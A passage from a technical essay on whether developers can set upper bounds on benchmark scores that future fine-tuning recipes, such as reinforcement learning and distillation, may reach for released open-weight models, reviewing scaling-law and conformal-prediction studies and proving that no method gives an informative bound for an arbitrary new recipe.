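After training, the model's first-try accuracy nearly tripled, but it could solve about 43 fewer of the 821 problems within 256 tries. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed. Lucky guesses explain little of the base model's advantage. When the researchers read its reasoning on the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, they found at least one sound derivation for 24. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model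 find its existing solutions more reliably but adds no fundamentally new ones.

Their own results only partly support this conclusion. They compared six reinforcement learning algorithms. After 150 steps, the models trained with three of them had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the 821 problems, and all six did on MATH500, an easier benchmark. The loss of coverage therefore seems to come with longer training rather than with reinforcement learning itself.

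*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026; RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) argues that if overtraining lowers pass@256 whether or not the model has gained new abilities, a fall in pass@256 can't show that it gained none. The study tracked individual problems through training and found that some initially unsolvable ones became solvable while others became unsolvable. When it restricted updates to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. Eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 1% chance per attempt fails eight times in a row 92% of the time. The rise in pass@256 is better evidence of new abilities because it doesn't depend on which problems were labeled unsolvable.

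Another reply to Yue and his co-authors is to train for longer, since they left open whether scaling up training could eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes prolonged training of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with periodic resets of the reference model that limits how far training can drift. Results improved by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains don't settle the dispute, because a model would also score higher if it only used its existing solutions more often. They do show that recipe classes can be combined, since the starting model was itself produced by distillation.

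Two 2026 studies of small models mostly support Yue and his co-authors. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. The study attributes most of the improvement to better formatting, with a modest gain in reasoning from sustained training. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints on the same benchmark. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and coverage at 256 tries rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as evidence that the model already had the knowledge. But coverage could have risen by at most 5.5 points, and it rose by 2.4, nearly half of that, so grade-school problems leave too little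 room to tell the two views apart.

Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the fact that a long solution succeeds only if every step does, so the chance of success falls exponentially with length. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the base model gets each right 70% of the time. It has about a 0.6% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries. If training on shorter problems raises the step accuracy to 90%, that chance rises to almost 100%. The model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach, without having learned any new kind of step.

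Even the milder view is a problem for the developer. In the run by Yue and colleagues, the trained model's first-try accuracy was still 41 points below the base model's pass@256. Because benchmarks usually count first tries, a better recipe could raise scores by closing much of that gap, without adding any new solutions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) accepts that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly works with what the base model has, and lists other ways to go further, including distillation, graded curricula, search and tools. Anyone who downloads the weights can use all of these methods.

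### Distillation and the missing teacher

In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) writes solutions, and the base model (the student) learns to reproduce them. The student can learn from solutions it would almost never have produced itself, whereas in reinforcement learning the model can learn from such a solution only after producing it.

DeepSeek compared the two methods on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. For one version it ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems. For the other it used only supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 examples that it had generated with its large reasoning model, R1. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these first-try scores:

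| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 25.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 7.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 17.0 |

The gap is small only on MATH-500, where both versions are near the top of the scale. The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, so it doesn't show that distillation is cheaper overall. But someone who already has a teacher available doesn't have to pay for that training, and they may also need few examples. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) fine-tuned the same base model on R1's answers to just 920 past AIME problems, and reports that this can work better than applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

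Alibaba published Qwen2.5-32B in 2024, and the teacher, R1, did not appear until January 2025. If Alibaba had wanted to state an upper bound at release, it could not have tried this recipe. A developer's pre-release measurements describe the base model and contain no information about next year's best teacher, so the predictor has to leave out something that strongly affects the score.

*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, includes an experiment that varies only the teacher model, though it tests factual knowledge rather than reasoning. A language model wrote large amounts of new text about 265 articles and short books, and Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter base model on that text. When GPT-4 wrote the text, the trained model's accuracy on questions about the originals, without access to them, rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Replacing GPT-4 with a model about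 as capable as the student lowered accuracy at every amount of text, although accuracy still improved with more text at the same rate. If reasoning students respond similarly, residuals from past distillation recipes will understate the errors on new ones whenever teachers improve.

### Whether pretraining sets a cap

Yang nevertheless argues that all post-training methods, including distillation, are "ultimately bounded by what pretraining provides". If this were true and the developer could measure the limit, the developer could use it as U. No recipe would exceed U, however different it was from earlier ones, so coverage would be 100% without requiring exchangeability.

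The main evidence is that producing a reasoning model can take very little data. Yang fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model, already trained to follow instructions, on 1,000 problems with solutions by Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 26.7 to 50.0. About half of the answers in the training data were wrong, and using the full pool of 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain. The model is unlikely to have learned to reason from so few examples, many of them faulty, so it probably had most of the ability before fine-tuning.

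That doesn't make the latent ability a limit. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 72.6 after training on 800 times as many examples. Its teacher and starting version also differed, so the 22.6-point difference doesn't measure the effect of more data alone, and Yang leaves open whether 1,000 examples could match that score. Yue and colleagues tested the question more directly by plotting pass@k for a distilled 7-billion-parameter model and its base. The distilled model was clearly ahead at every k, while models trained by reinforcement learning lost their lead as k grew. The distilled model should not have stayed ahead if the base model's pass@k capped what fine-tuning can reach.

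Yang's experiment with articles and books is another problem for a cap, because the student picked up facts it had evidently not learned in its original pretraining. Yang classes this as continued pretraining, so it doesn't contradict the claim as stated. But a user with the weights can also continue pretraining, and a developer's bound has to cover whatever users do. With enough data and compute, further training can replace most of what the developer put into the weights, so any cap has to assume that the user has limited amounts of both.

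A developer might still try to cap the score that reinforcement learning alone can reach, using the base model's pass@256, which Yue and his co-authors treat as a stand-in for the upper limit. In their main run, this would have given a bound of 69.1, well above the final score of 28.3. But the bound depends on the choice of k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing finds the right one within 1,024 tries 64% of the time, and the bound climbs towards a trivial 100 as k grows. At any k low enough to be informative, the only reason to trust the cap is that past recipes have stayed below it. Applying it to a new class of recipes therefore means assuming that the new class behaves like the old ones, and the cap was supposed to replace that assumption.

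### Recipes that survive by beating earlier ones

Exchangeability would be doubtful even within one class, because people don't pick recipes at random. They try many variants, publish those that beat the existing ones, and build the next round on the winners. They rarely report failed attempts, though *DeepSeek-R1* describes some, such as rewarding individual steps of the reasoning. The developer's ten recipes were therefore selected for their performance, and people will probably adopt the next one widely because it beat them.

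Counting record-setters, as in the previous section, tests directly for such a trend. The test requires a single number for each recipe, such as its average residual over the same set of base models. Raw scores on different models would not work, because later base models are stronger and would set records under any recipe.

Among ten exchangeable recipes, the expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.93, or about three, with a standard deviation of 1.17. The exact probability of a given number of records is the fraction of all 10! orderings that have that many.

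| Records among ten recipes | Chance of at least this many if recipes are exchangeable |
|---|---|
| 3 | 62% |
| 4 | 29% |
| 5 | 9.5% |
| 6 | 2.0% |
| 7 | 0.3% |

A developer that wants at most a 5% risk of a false alarm should reject exchangeability at six or more records. The test assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it is weak with so few recipes. If each new recipe had an even chance of beating all its predecessors, the developer would see six or more records only half the time. The eleventh recipe would then have a 50% chance of beating the first ten, compared with 9% under exchangeability. Measuring drift in the scores, which the next section covers, can be more sensitive because it uses the size of each improvement as well as its rank.

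Ties weaken the test further. If a recipe has to beat the old record outright, ties can only reduce the count of records, which keeps the false-alarm rate below the figures in the table but makes real progress harder to detect. Ties are common on short benchmarks. In Yang's comparison of 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, two models share a score of 50.0 on AIME 2024, or 15 of 30 problems. When the record is already near the maximum score, a better recipe may be unable to beat it.

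Dependence between recipes has the opposite effect. Many recipes are small modifications of the one before. If each were equally likely to be a little better or a little worse than its predecessor, the results would follow a random walk, and ten recipes would produce six or more records 18% of the time even with no upward trend. Six records would still be evidence against exchangeability, which a random walk also violates, but they would not prove steady progress. If only record-setting recipes reach the developer's files, the developer will count ten records out of ten, and that count will reflect what people choose to publish as well as how fast methods improve.

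The six algorithms that Yue and his co-authors compared allow a small trial of the test, since all of them started from the same base model. Their first-try accuracies on the 821 problems after 150 steps, by year of publication, were:

- 2017: PPO 26.8%
- 2024: GRPO 25.1%, RLOO 28.1%, ReMax 23.8%
- 2025: Reinforce++ 28.0%, DAPO 26.5%

Two of the six algorithms, PPO and RLOO, set records, however the algorithms are ordered within each year. The expected number would be 2.45 if the six were in random order. Six algorithms on one base model are limited evidence, but they don't suggest that later algorithms are better than earlier ones. Their scores all lie within 4.3 points of each other, and the weakest is 13.6 points above the base model. Recipes within a class can therefore look exchangeable even if the arrival of the class raised scores sharply.

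A developer with ten supervised recipes, three of which set records, would pass the test comfortably, but the eleventh recipe could still be the first to use reinforcement learning. A later section gives the formal argument that no statistic computed from the first ten could rule this out.

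## How bounds fitted to earlier models fared on later ones

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, checked how often later models exceeded a bound fitted to earlier ones. Their data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public Hugging Face ranking of thousands of fine-tuned models on the same six benchmarks, which closed in March 2025. They used each model's score and the compute that went into pretraining its base model to estimate how high fine-tuned models score at each level of compute. They grouped models with similar pretraining compute, whatever recipe had produced them.

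### Fitting on one period and testing on the next

The bound is the score that 98% of fine-tuned models at a given level of compute do not exceed, so the miss rate is 2%. Zhang and his co-authors modelled it as an S-shaped curve,

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz)),

where z is the base-10 logarithm of the compute. The curve rises from a floor of y₀ towards a ceiling of y₀ + L, and b cannot be negative, so more compute never lowers the bound.

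The four constants were fitted by minimizing the pinball loss. A model that scores r points above the curve adds 0.98r to this loss, and a model r points below it adds 0.02r. Raising the curve by a point therefore reduces the loss by 0.98 for each model above the curve and increases it by 0.02 for each model below. The two effects balance when 2% of the models lie above the curve, so minimizing the loss places the curve at the 98th percentile.

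They avoided using the highest score because it keeps rising as people fine-tune more models, even if their recipes do not improve, and because it can depend on a single odd result. One fine-tune of Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, scored 83 on the reasoning benchmark BBH and 48 on MATH Level 5, while the next best model on the same base scored 36 and 8. Such outliers may come from training on the test questions, but if they are genuine, they are the cases a developer most needs to know about. A base model with 146 derivatives, like the IBM one mentioned earlier, should have about three that score above a 98% bound.

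The test used four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve on each of the first three and checked it on the next. They left out later models whose pretraining compute fell outside the range of the fitting period. The test therefore doesn't cover extrapolation to larger base models, and a developer's next release may well use one.

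On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, coverage in the next period stayed within two percentage points of the 98% target. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics, more later models exceeded the bound than the target allows, mainly in the earliest of the three tests. The same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. The paper plots these shortfalls but doesn't state their size in the text. The largest deviations were concentrated in a few ranges of middle to high compute.

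The models that exceeded the mathematics bound in the earliest test appeared between July and September 2024, months before DeepSeek released R1. Reinforcement learning for reasoning had not yet spread, so the bound failed even without a new class of recipe.

### What two points mean at a 2% miss rate

At 96% coverage, two points below the 98% target, the miss rate is 4%, twice what the developer agreed to tolerate. At a 90% target, a two-point shortfall would raise the miss rate only from 10% to 12%. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so no bound's coverage can be more than two points above the 98% target, and the trivial bound of 100 would pass this test on every benchmark.

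Coverage therefore has to be read together with a measure of tightness, such as the pinball loss, which also penalizes a bound for lying far above the scores. On a scale of 0 to 100, the S-shaped curve had an average loss of 0.49 in the next period. A flat line that gave every model the same bound regardless of compute had a loss of 0.62, so using compute reduced the loss by only about a fifth.

Averaged over the six benchmarks and three tests, coverage was off by 1.8 points in the period used for fitting and by 2.2 points in the next period, so most of the average error would have been there even if no time had passed. But this average combines four benchmarks where coverage hardly changed between periods with two where it changed more.

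Reliably telling a 2% miss rate from a 4% one takes roughly 400 independent models. The July to September period had 357 models built on base models with at least ten derivatives in that period. That would be nearly enough if they were independent, but 176 were fine-tunes of either Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B, and an unknown number shared recipes.

The method is quantile regression, which has no finite-sample guarantee. A developer could add a conformal step, using the curve's residuals on separate models. For 98% coverage, this requires at least 49 cases, or 49 recipes if the guarantee must cover a new recipe exchangeable with the old ones. The step would account for the curve's imperfect fit within a period but not for a change between periods, because the new residuals would then come from a different distribution.

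### The stable benchmarks are the ones fine-tuning barely changes

New models do not necessarily use new recipes. Each test covers only the next period, and many people who fine-tuned a model in July 2024 were presumably using methods already common in June. A more serious problem is that the recipe makes little difference on the four stable benchmarks. Zhang et al. compared base models with their fine-tuned versions and found by far the largest gains on IFEval and MATH Level 5.

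| Benchmark | What it tests | Fitted bound at 10²⁴ operations of pretraining compute | Gain from fine-tuning | Coverage in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 83 | large | too low in the earliest test |
| MATH Level 5 | competition mathematics | 54 | large | too low, most clearly in the earliest test |
| BBH | varied reasoning tasks | 70 | small | within two points |
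| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42 | small | within two points |
| MuSR | multi-step reasoning | 54 | small | within two points |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge across many subjects | 56 | small | within two points |

The bound failed on the two benchmarks where fine-tuning has a large effect. Its success on the other four is weak evidence that recipes are exchangeable, because even a very unusual recipe would have changed those scores little. MATH Level 5 is the closer comparison for a developer worried about a capability that fine-tuning can raise a lot.

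The count of four stable benchmarks out of six also depends on the choice of benchmarks. In the leaderboard's older version, which used a different set, scores on several benchmarks, including the grade-school mathematics set GSM8K, rose sharply between the first two periods, and all of them had levelled off by the third. In separate data on frontier models, MATH Level 5 scores did not tend to rise with compute, so compute alone would have given no basis for a bound.

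Zhang and colleagues say that a "qualitatively new recipe class or architecture family" could raise attainable scores even if pretraining compute stayed the same. The old bounds would then show "systematic under-coverage in the next-period evaluation" and would need to be refitted. Refitting takes fairly little evaluation, since they recovered nearly the same curves from a well-chosen subset of models using about 20% of the full evaluation budget. But a developer who refits after the next period has already released the weights under the old bound.

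### Models from after the leaderboard closed

To cover later releases, Zhang and his co-authors evaluated about 2,400 more open-weight models, which were released between April 2024 and March 2026 and had never been on the leaderboard. (Their breakdown of the new models by base model family adds up to only 1,346.) They chose models with many likes on Hugging Face and manually added some recent releases from well-known laboratories.

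The bounds fitted to leaderboard data stayed above the best new results on most benchmarks. The main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5, where the bound rose mostly for base models with high pretraining compute, with little sign of a general rise among smaller ones. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning similarly produced large gains for large models and almost none for small ones.

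This is the study's closest test of a new class of recipe, because some of the later models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade, were trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The other five bounds apparently still held with these models included. It is unclear how much weight that deserves, because the paper doesn't report coverage by recipe class or how many models belong to the new class. Most of the models in the breakdown were also fine-tunes of older base models. The new families it lists by name, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3, account for 171 of the 1,346.

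A further analysis gives an idea of how far a bound can move. Instead of pretraining compute, it uses the number of parameters and the release date, and it fits the 98th percentile to old and new models together. The estimates for a model with 13 billion parameters are:

| Benchmark | At the earliest date | At the latest date | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% | 91 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% | 37 points |

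Nobody predicted these later values from the earlier ones, so they describe the whole period and are not a held-out test. They also don't isolate the effect of recipes, because developers changed pretraining for models of this size during the same years, in particular by using more data. That change may be why MMLU-Pro rose by 37 points at a fixed size while its bound at fixed compute hardly moved.

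Even so, the figures for mathematics should worry a developer. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 13 trillion tokens uses 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. For that compute, the fit that ignored release dates gives a bound of 54 on MATH Level 5, while the fit that includes them gives 94 for the latest models of that size. The two fits use different inputs, so the comparison is rough, but the 40-point gap is much larger than any residual in the invented example.

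Leaked test questions could account for part of the rise. Zhang and his co-authors tested for this by checking whether models released after the AIME 2025 competition did better on it than expected from their scores on MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark. Across 90 models, those released afterward did slightly better than expected, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This is some reassurance about AIME 2025, but the check can't detect leakage of the older mathematics problems, which could have raised the scores of all 90 models.

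### Intervals for models nobody has evaluated

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, work with data from the same leaderboard but aim at a prediction interval for a single model that has not yet been through the benchmarks. They give each family of models, such as Llama 3 or Qwen 2, a hidden vector of skills α. The skills of one member of the family are then

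θ = α + βᵀx,

where x contains its size and the amount of data used in training, and β measures how much these matter. The skills determine its expected score on each benchmark through another S-shaped curve, which starts at the score a model would get by guessing. Actual scores scatter around the expected one according to a beta distribution.

Cai and colleagues assume that the family vectors follow a normal distribution. A normal distribution fitted to ten families gives a 99% bound for an eleventh, whereas hierarchical conformal prediction would need 99 families to give a nontrivial bound. The difference comes entirely from the assumed shape of the upper tail, which ten families are far too few to check. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the families are a working grouping, not a probability sample, and that their theory measures uncertainty under the fitted model. Their proofs also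 require the number of families to grow, though the number of models in each can stay fixed, so their method is limited by the number of families, as the conformal method is.

Models in a family here share a pretraining procedure, data sources and architecture, but the equation has no term for the fine-tuning recipe. The intervals therefore apply to new models, not new recipes. A developer could regroup the data so that each recipe, rather than each family, had its own α. The bound for a new class of recipe would then hold only if its α came from the same normal distribution as the old ones.

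### Calibrating in the direction of the extrapolation

Conformal methods appear in Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, which predicts a model's validation loss, a measure of prediction error that falls as the model improves. The usual purpose of such a law is to predict an expensive training run from cheap ones. Errors on randomly chosen runs would understate the uncertainty, because a random run usually has neighbours on all sides among the runs used for fitting. Bryant and Liu therefore collect their calibration errors along the axis they want to extrapolate, such as compute:

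1. Sort the training runs by compute.
2. Fit the law to the lowest 40% of them.
3. Predict every run above the cut and record the errors.
4. Move the cut up by 5% of the runs and repeat, until it passes 85%.
5. Use the sorted errors to set a 90% band around a new prediction, allowing 5% of errors on either side.

A common alternative is to refit the law to resampled data and report how much the predictions vary, but this can understate the error. The variation shrinks as the number of runs grows, even if the law has the wrong shape and all its predictions are off in the same direction.

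However, their errors are not exchangeable in the sense the coverage proof requires. With 100 training runs, the ten cuts produce 375 errors from only 60 runs, and the 15 largest runs supply 150 of those errors. The rank formula counts all 375 as separate cases. The errors also come from fits that extrapolate over different distances, and the new prediction may extrapolate further than most of those fits did.

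Bryant and Liu held out for testing roughly the tenth of runs with the most compute or the most data. They also tested on seven large runs from another study, with 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the runs in the fit. They plot the bands in an appendix but don't report a coverage rate, and seven runs are too few to reliably distinguish 90% coverage from 80%. All seven would fall inside their bands 48% of the time if the true coverage were 90%, and 21% of the time if it were 80%.

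None of this tests a new recipe, because Bryant and Liu restricted each dataset to a single training recipe before fitting. They warn that changes to the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule or the data distribution would alter the fitted constants. A developer with ten recipes could still apply their idea across recipes by sorting them by date, fitting the predictor to the first four and recording its error on the fifth, then fitting it to the first five and recording its error on the sixth, and so on. Unlike ordinary residuals, the resulting six errors would reflect how far each recipe went beyond its predecessors. Even if they were exchangeable with the next error, six errors could support a coverage guarantee of at most 6/7, or about 86%. A later section explains how to turn past drift into a margin.

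### Whether measurements before fine-tuning predict the result

All these bounds start from a prediction, which may itself be poor. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model by continuing its pretraining with different objectives, data mixtures and filters. They fine-tuned each variant on commonsense reasoning, answering questions with retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs, they asked which variant would do better after fine-tuning.

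Choosing the variant with lower perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts the next word, was wrong in 62% to 67% of pairs, depending on the task. Lower perplexity generally goes with better results after fine-tuning across models of different sizes, but here, among models of the same size, the relation was reversed. This is probably because some variants had learned to fill in missing spans of text, which earlier work had found useful for fine-tuning and which next-word perplexity does not measure. Choosing by perplexity on missing spans was right in 61% to 70% of pairs, and choosing by accuracy on document-based questions, with five worked examples in the prompt, was right in 70% to 77%.

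Zeng and colleagues then trained a classifier to combine five such measurements. In each of 20 repetitions, they trained it on 60% of the variants and tested it on pairs from the rest. It was wrong about a quarter of the time, mostly on pairs with similar results. Its accuracy was about 50% for the fifth of pairs whose results differed least, and about 90% for the fifth that differed most.

Under exchangeability, a weak predictor makes a conformal bound looser but still valid. The danger is greater when a developer learns from models of many sizes that lower perplexity means a higher score, then applies this to a new release that differs from its predecessors mainly in how it was pretrained. The predictor could then err in the wrong direction for that model.

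Zeng and his co-authors held out pretraining variants, but all their fine-tuning was supervised, and they leave other techniques to future work. When they trained the classifier on one kind of task and tested it on another, its accuracy usually fell by only 2% to 3%, so new fine-tuning data within a familiar class did little harm to their rankings. However, a new recipe that raised every model's score by 30 points could leave the rankings unchanged and still invalidate an upper bound on the score.

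### Guarantees about questions

Other conformal studies allow the model itself to change, but they treat each question as a separate case. The method returns a set of possible answers to each question and guarantees that the set contains the correct one with, say, 90% probability. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the trained weights fixed and changed only the numerical precision of the weights and the temperature, which controls how sharply a model favours its top answers. When the settings matched those used for calibration, coverage on MMLU-Pro averaged 90.2% across eight small models. When they differed, it averaged 63.9%, and 50.8% for the worst choice of calibration settings. Calibrating on all the settings mixed together gave only 68.6%. In *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large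 Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) consider a model that its owner keeps training on new subjects, and reweight the calibration questions to match the estimated mix of subjects in the test. Both studies have plenty of calibration cases because one model can answer many questions. The developer's case is a whole model after a recipe, so thousands of questions answered by that model still give only one residual. The first study does suggest that residuals are fragile, since a change much smaller than a new fine-tuning recipe cut coverage by more than a quarter.

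### What a direct test would need

None of these studies sets a conformal bound on benchmark scores with one group of recipes and then checks it on recipes from outside the group. A developer with good records could run such a test by computing the bound for each past base model from only the recipes known when that model came out, then counting how many later recipes raised the model's score above the bound. The test would need roughly 75 independent later recipes to distinguish 90% coverage from 80% reliably. Most of those recipes would belong to familiar classes, however. New classes appear much less often, and each one counts as a single trial no matter how many models people fine-tune with it.

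## Why no method can give an informative bound for an arbitrary new recipe

New classes of recipe appear too rarely for a developer to learn from experience how often a bound holds for them. The developer might instead look for a method whose guarantee holds for any new recipe. Always stating a bound of 100 is one such method, and a short proof shows that no other can do much better. The proof compares two scenarios that the developer can't tell apart until after the release.

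### Two worlds that look the same before release

Let D be everything the developer can know before release, including the 200 past cases, the new base model's own measurements and any expert advice. A procedure computes a bound U from D, possibly using random numbers that are independent of everything else. Consider two worlds in which D has the same distribution. In the first, the next recipe behaves like the ten old ones, and we even grant that all 201 cases are exchangeable. In the second, the next recipe raises the new model's score to 100.

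Suppose that a procedure has at least 90% coverage in both worlds.

1. In the second world the score is always 100, so it stays within the bound only if U = 100. The procedure must therefore state 100 at least 90% of the time there.
2. U depends only on D and the random numbers, which have the same distribution in both worlds, so U has the same distribution in both worlds too.
3. The procedure must therefore also state 100 at least 90% of the time in the first world, where the ordinary conformal procedure, with its bound of 49, already has 90% coverage.

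With subscripts for the two worlds, this is

0.9 ≤ P₂(Y ≤ U) = P₂(U = 100) = P₁(U = 100).

The equalities also imply that if a procedure returns an informative bound (one below 100) with probability q in the first world, its coverage in the second is exactly 1 − q. The conformal procedure in the example almost never returns 100, so its coverage in the second world is close to zero.

The 90% in the conclusion can't be raised. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) mentions a method that ignores the data and returns the whole number line with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise. The developer's equivalent is to state a bound of 100 with probability 90% and 0 otherwise. This has at least 90% coverage in every world and an average bound of 90, but it gives no information about the model.

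### What the proof takes for granted

The developer has to set the bound before seeing any result of the new recipe. If the developer can run the recipe on the new model, the result becomes part of D, and D no longer has the same distribution in the two worlds. So the proof applies to recipes the developer can't try, because nobody has invented them or because they need a teacher that doesn't exist yet.

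The proof also requires that the two worlds can agree on D. This is easy to accept for past residuals, since the effect of ten supervised recipes on older models doesn't depend on a recipe invented next year. It is less obvious for measurements of the new model. If the developer trusts the pass@256 cap discussed earlier, a pass@256 of 69 rules out the second world and the proof no longer applies, but the bound then depends entirely on the cap being correct.

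A guarantee for an arbitrary new recipe has to hold in both worlds. The proof shows that no method can promise 90% coverage in both with a bound of 49. This does not mean that the bound will fail for the next recipe, which may be quite ordinary.

Finally, the argument assumes that a score of 100 is attainable. On some benchmarks, faulty answer keys keep even a perfect model below 100, but the argument works for any score s that the developer's assumptions allow. If the new recipe always produces s in the second world, the same steps show that U must be s or higher at least 90% of the time in the first. Suppose the developer assumes that no recipe can take a model more than 30 points above its prediction. For the model with a predicted score of 40, a guarantee that covers every recipe allowed by this assumption requires a bound of 70 or higher at least 90% of the time. Always adding 30 points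 to the prediction is sufficient, and this bound depends only on the prediction and the assumption, not on the 200 residuals.

### Why "infinite" becomes "100"

Theorems of this kind usually imply that a prediction set must be infinitely long to guarantee coverage under every possible shift, because they concern outcomes that can be any real number, where no finite bound is certain to hold. If a method returns an infinitely long set even 90% of the time, the average length of its sets is infinite.

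A benchmark score has a known maximum, so the set from 0 to 100 always contains the score. The upper bound U = 100 is finite, but it is no more informative than an infinite bound because it excludes no possible score. If the developer instead reported the log-odds of a score s, ln(s/(100 − s)), a score of 49 would become −0.04, 99 would become 4.6, and 100 would become infinity. The same bound would then be U = ∞, although the model and the recipe had not changed.

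A bounded scale also simplifies the proof, because the outcome in the second world can be set to the maximum, 100. The real line has no highest value, so a proof there has to place the outcome very far away and allow a small probability that the set still contains it.

### When anything about the next outcome may change

Several published theorems reach related conclusions but differ in how far they let the future depart from the past. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) allows an unannounced shift of any size. In its setting, a forecaster receives observations one at a time and issues a prediction set before each new outcome. The desired guarantee is that, with high probability, every set in the sequence has a miss rate of at most α given the data so far.

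Fang proves that no procedure with bounded prediction sets can guarantee coverage at every time step for every process. If a procedure's set at some time t is bounded, then for any small number ε there is a shifted process that matches the original in everything the forecaster sees before the outcome at time t. Under the shifted process, in all but a fraction ε of histories, the set misses that outcome with probability at least 1 − ε. The construction draws the new outcome from a bell curve centred far beyond the values the set is likely to contain. If each time step is a recipe, this is the two-world argument on an unbounded scale.

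But the forecaster will make many more predictions, so Fang can replace the guarantee for every set with one for the average miss rate over time. One certain miss adds only 1/t to the average over t steps. A shift could still come at any step, so the procedure can issue an informative set only when a miss would leave the average within the target. For a 10% target, the first nine sets must be unbounded, except with a small probability fixed in advance. In Fang's simulations, which had a 5% target and two shifts, the procedure that controlled the average over the latest 500 steps issued unbounded sets 96% of the time.

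A guarantee on the average miss rate is also a poor substitute for a bound on the new recipe when a developer has one release to decide on. The average could stay low even if every miss fell on a new class of recipe, provided there were enough familiar recipes in between.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) also lets the relation between inputs and outcomes change freely, but it studies classifiers. For each input, the classifier returns a set of possible labels, which must contain the true label at least 90% of the time within each class. The analyst has unlimited labeled data from the old setting and unlimited inputs, but no labels, from the new one.

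Their proof compares two versions of the new setting with the same inputs. Suppose that a disputed region contains 20% of all inputs, and that another 5% of inputs lie elsewhere and belong to a certain class in both versions. In the first version, nothing in the disputed region belongs to the class, and in the second, everything there does. The disputed region then holds 80% of the class in the second version, so covering 90% of the class requires adding its label to at least 87.5% of the inputs there. The analyst can't tell the versions apart and must add the label to disputed inputs just as often in the first, where it is always wrong. This adds at least 0.175 useless labels to the average set. If the whole class lay in the disputed region, the 87.5% would become 90%, as in the two-world proof. The number of useless labels therefore depends on how much of the class is in dispute, and for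 a developer facing an untried recipe, every future score is in dispute.

### When only the mix of cases changes

Even *covariate shift*, a much milder change, causes problems. Under covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, but the distribution of outcomes for any given kind of case stays the same. For the developer, this would mean that future users might fine-tune larger models or spend more compute, but a given model with a given recipe would score as it would have before.

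Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, assume that the analyst has complete past cases and the features, but not the outcomes, of some future ones. They consider methods that guarantee 90% coverage in finite samples for every possible covariate shift, without knowing how the mix of features changes. For almost every possible outcome, the prediction set from such a method must include that outcome with probability at least 90%, whatever the true distribution. If the set runs from 0 to an upper bound U on a score out of 100, then U must reach scores arbitrarily close to 100 at least 90% of the time, so it must equal 100 at least 90% of the time.

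Even so mild a shift leads to the same result because the features can vary continuously, which allows an arbitrary shift to look like a covariate shift. A feature with unlimited decimal places could carry, in digits too small to matter for anything else, information about both the outcome and whether the case belongs to the future population. No finite sample would reveal this. The proof by Yang and colleagues uses an earlier theorem by Shah and Peters, which shows that without further assumptions, no useful test can tell whether two quantities are independent once a continuous third one is known.

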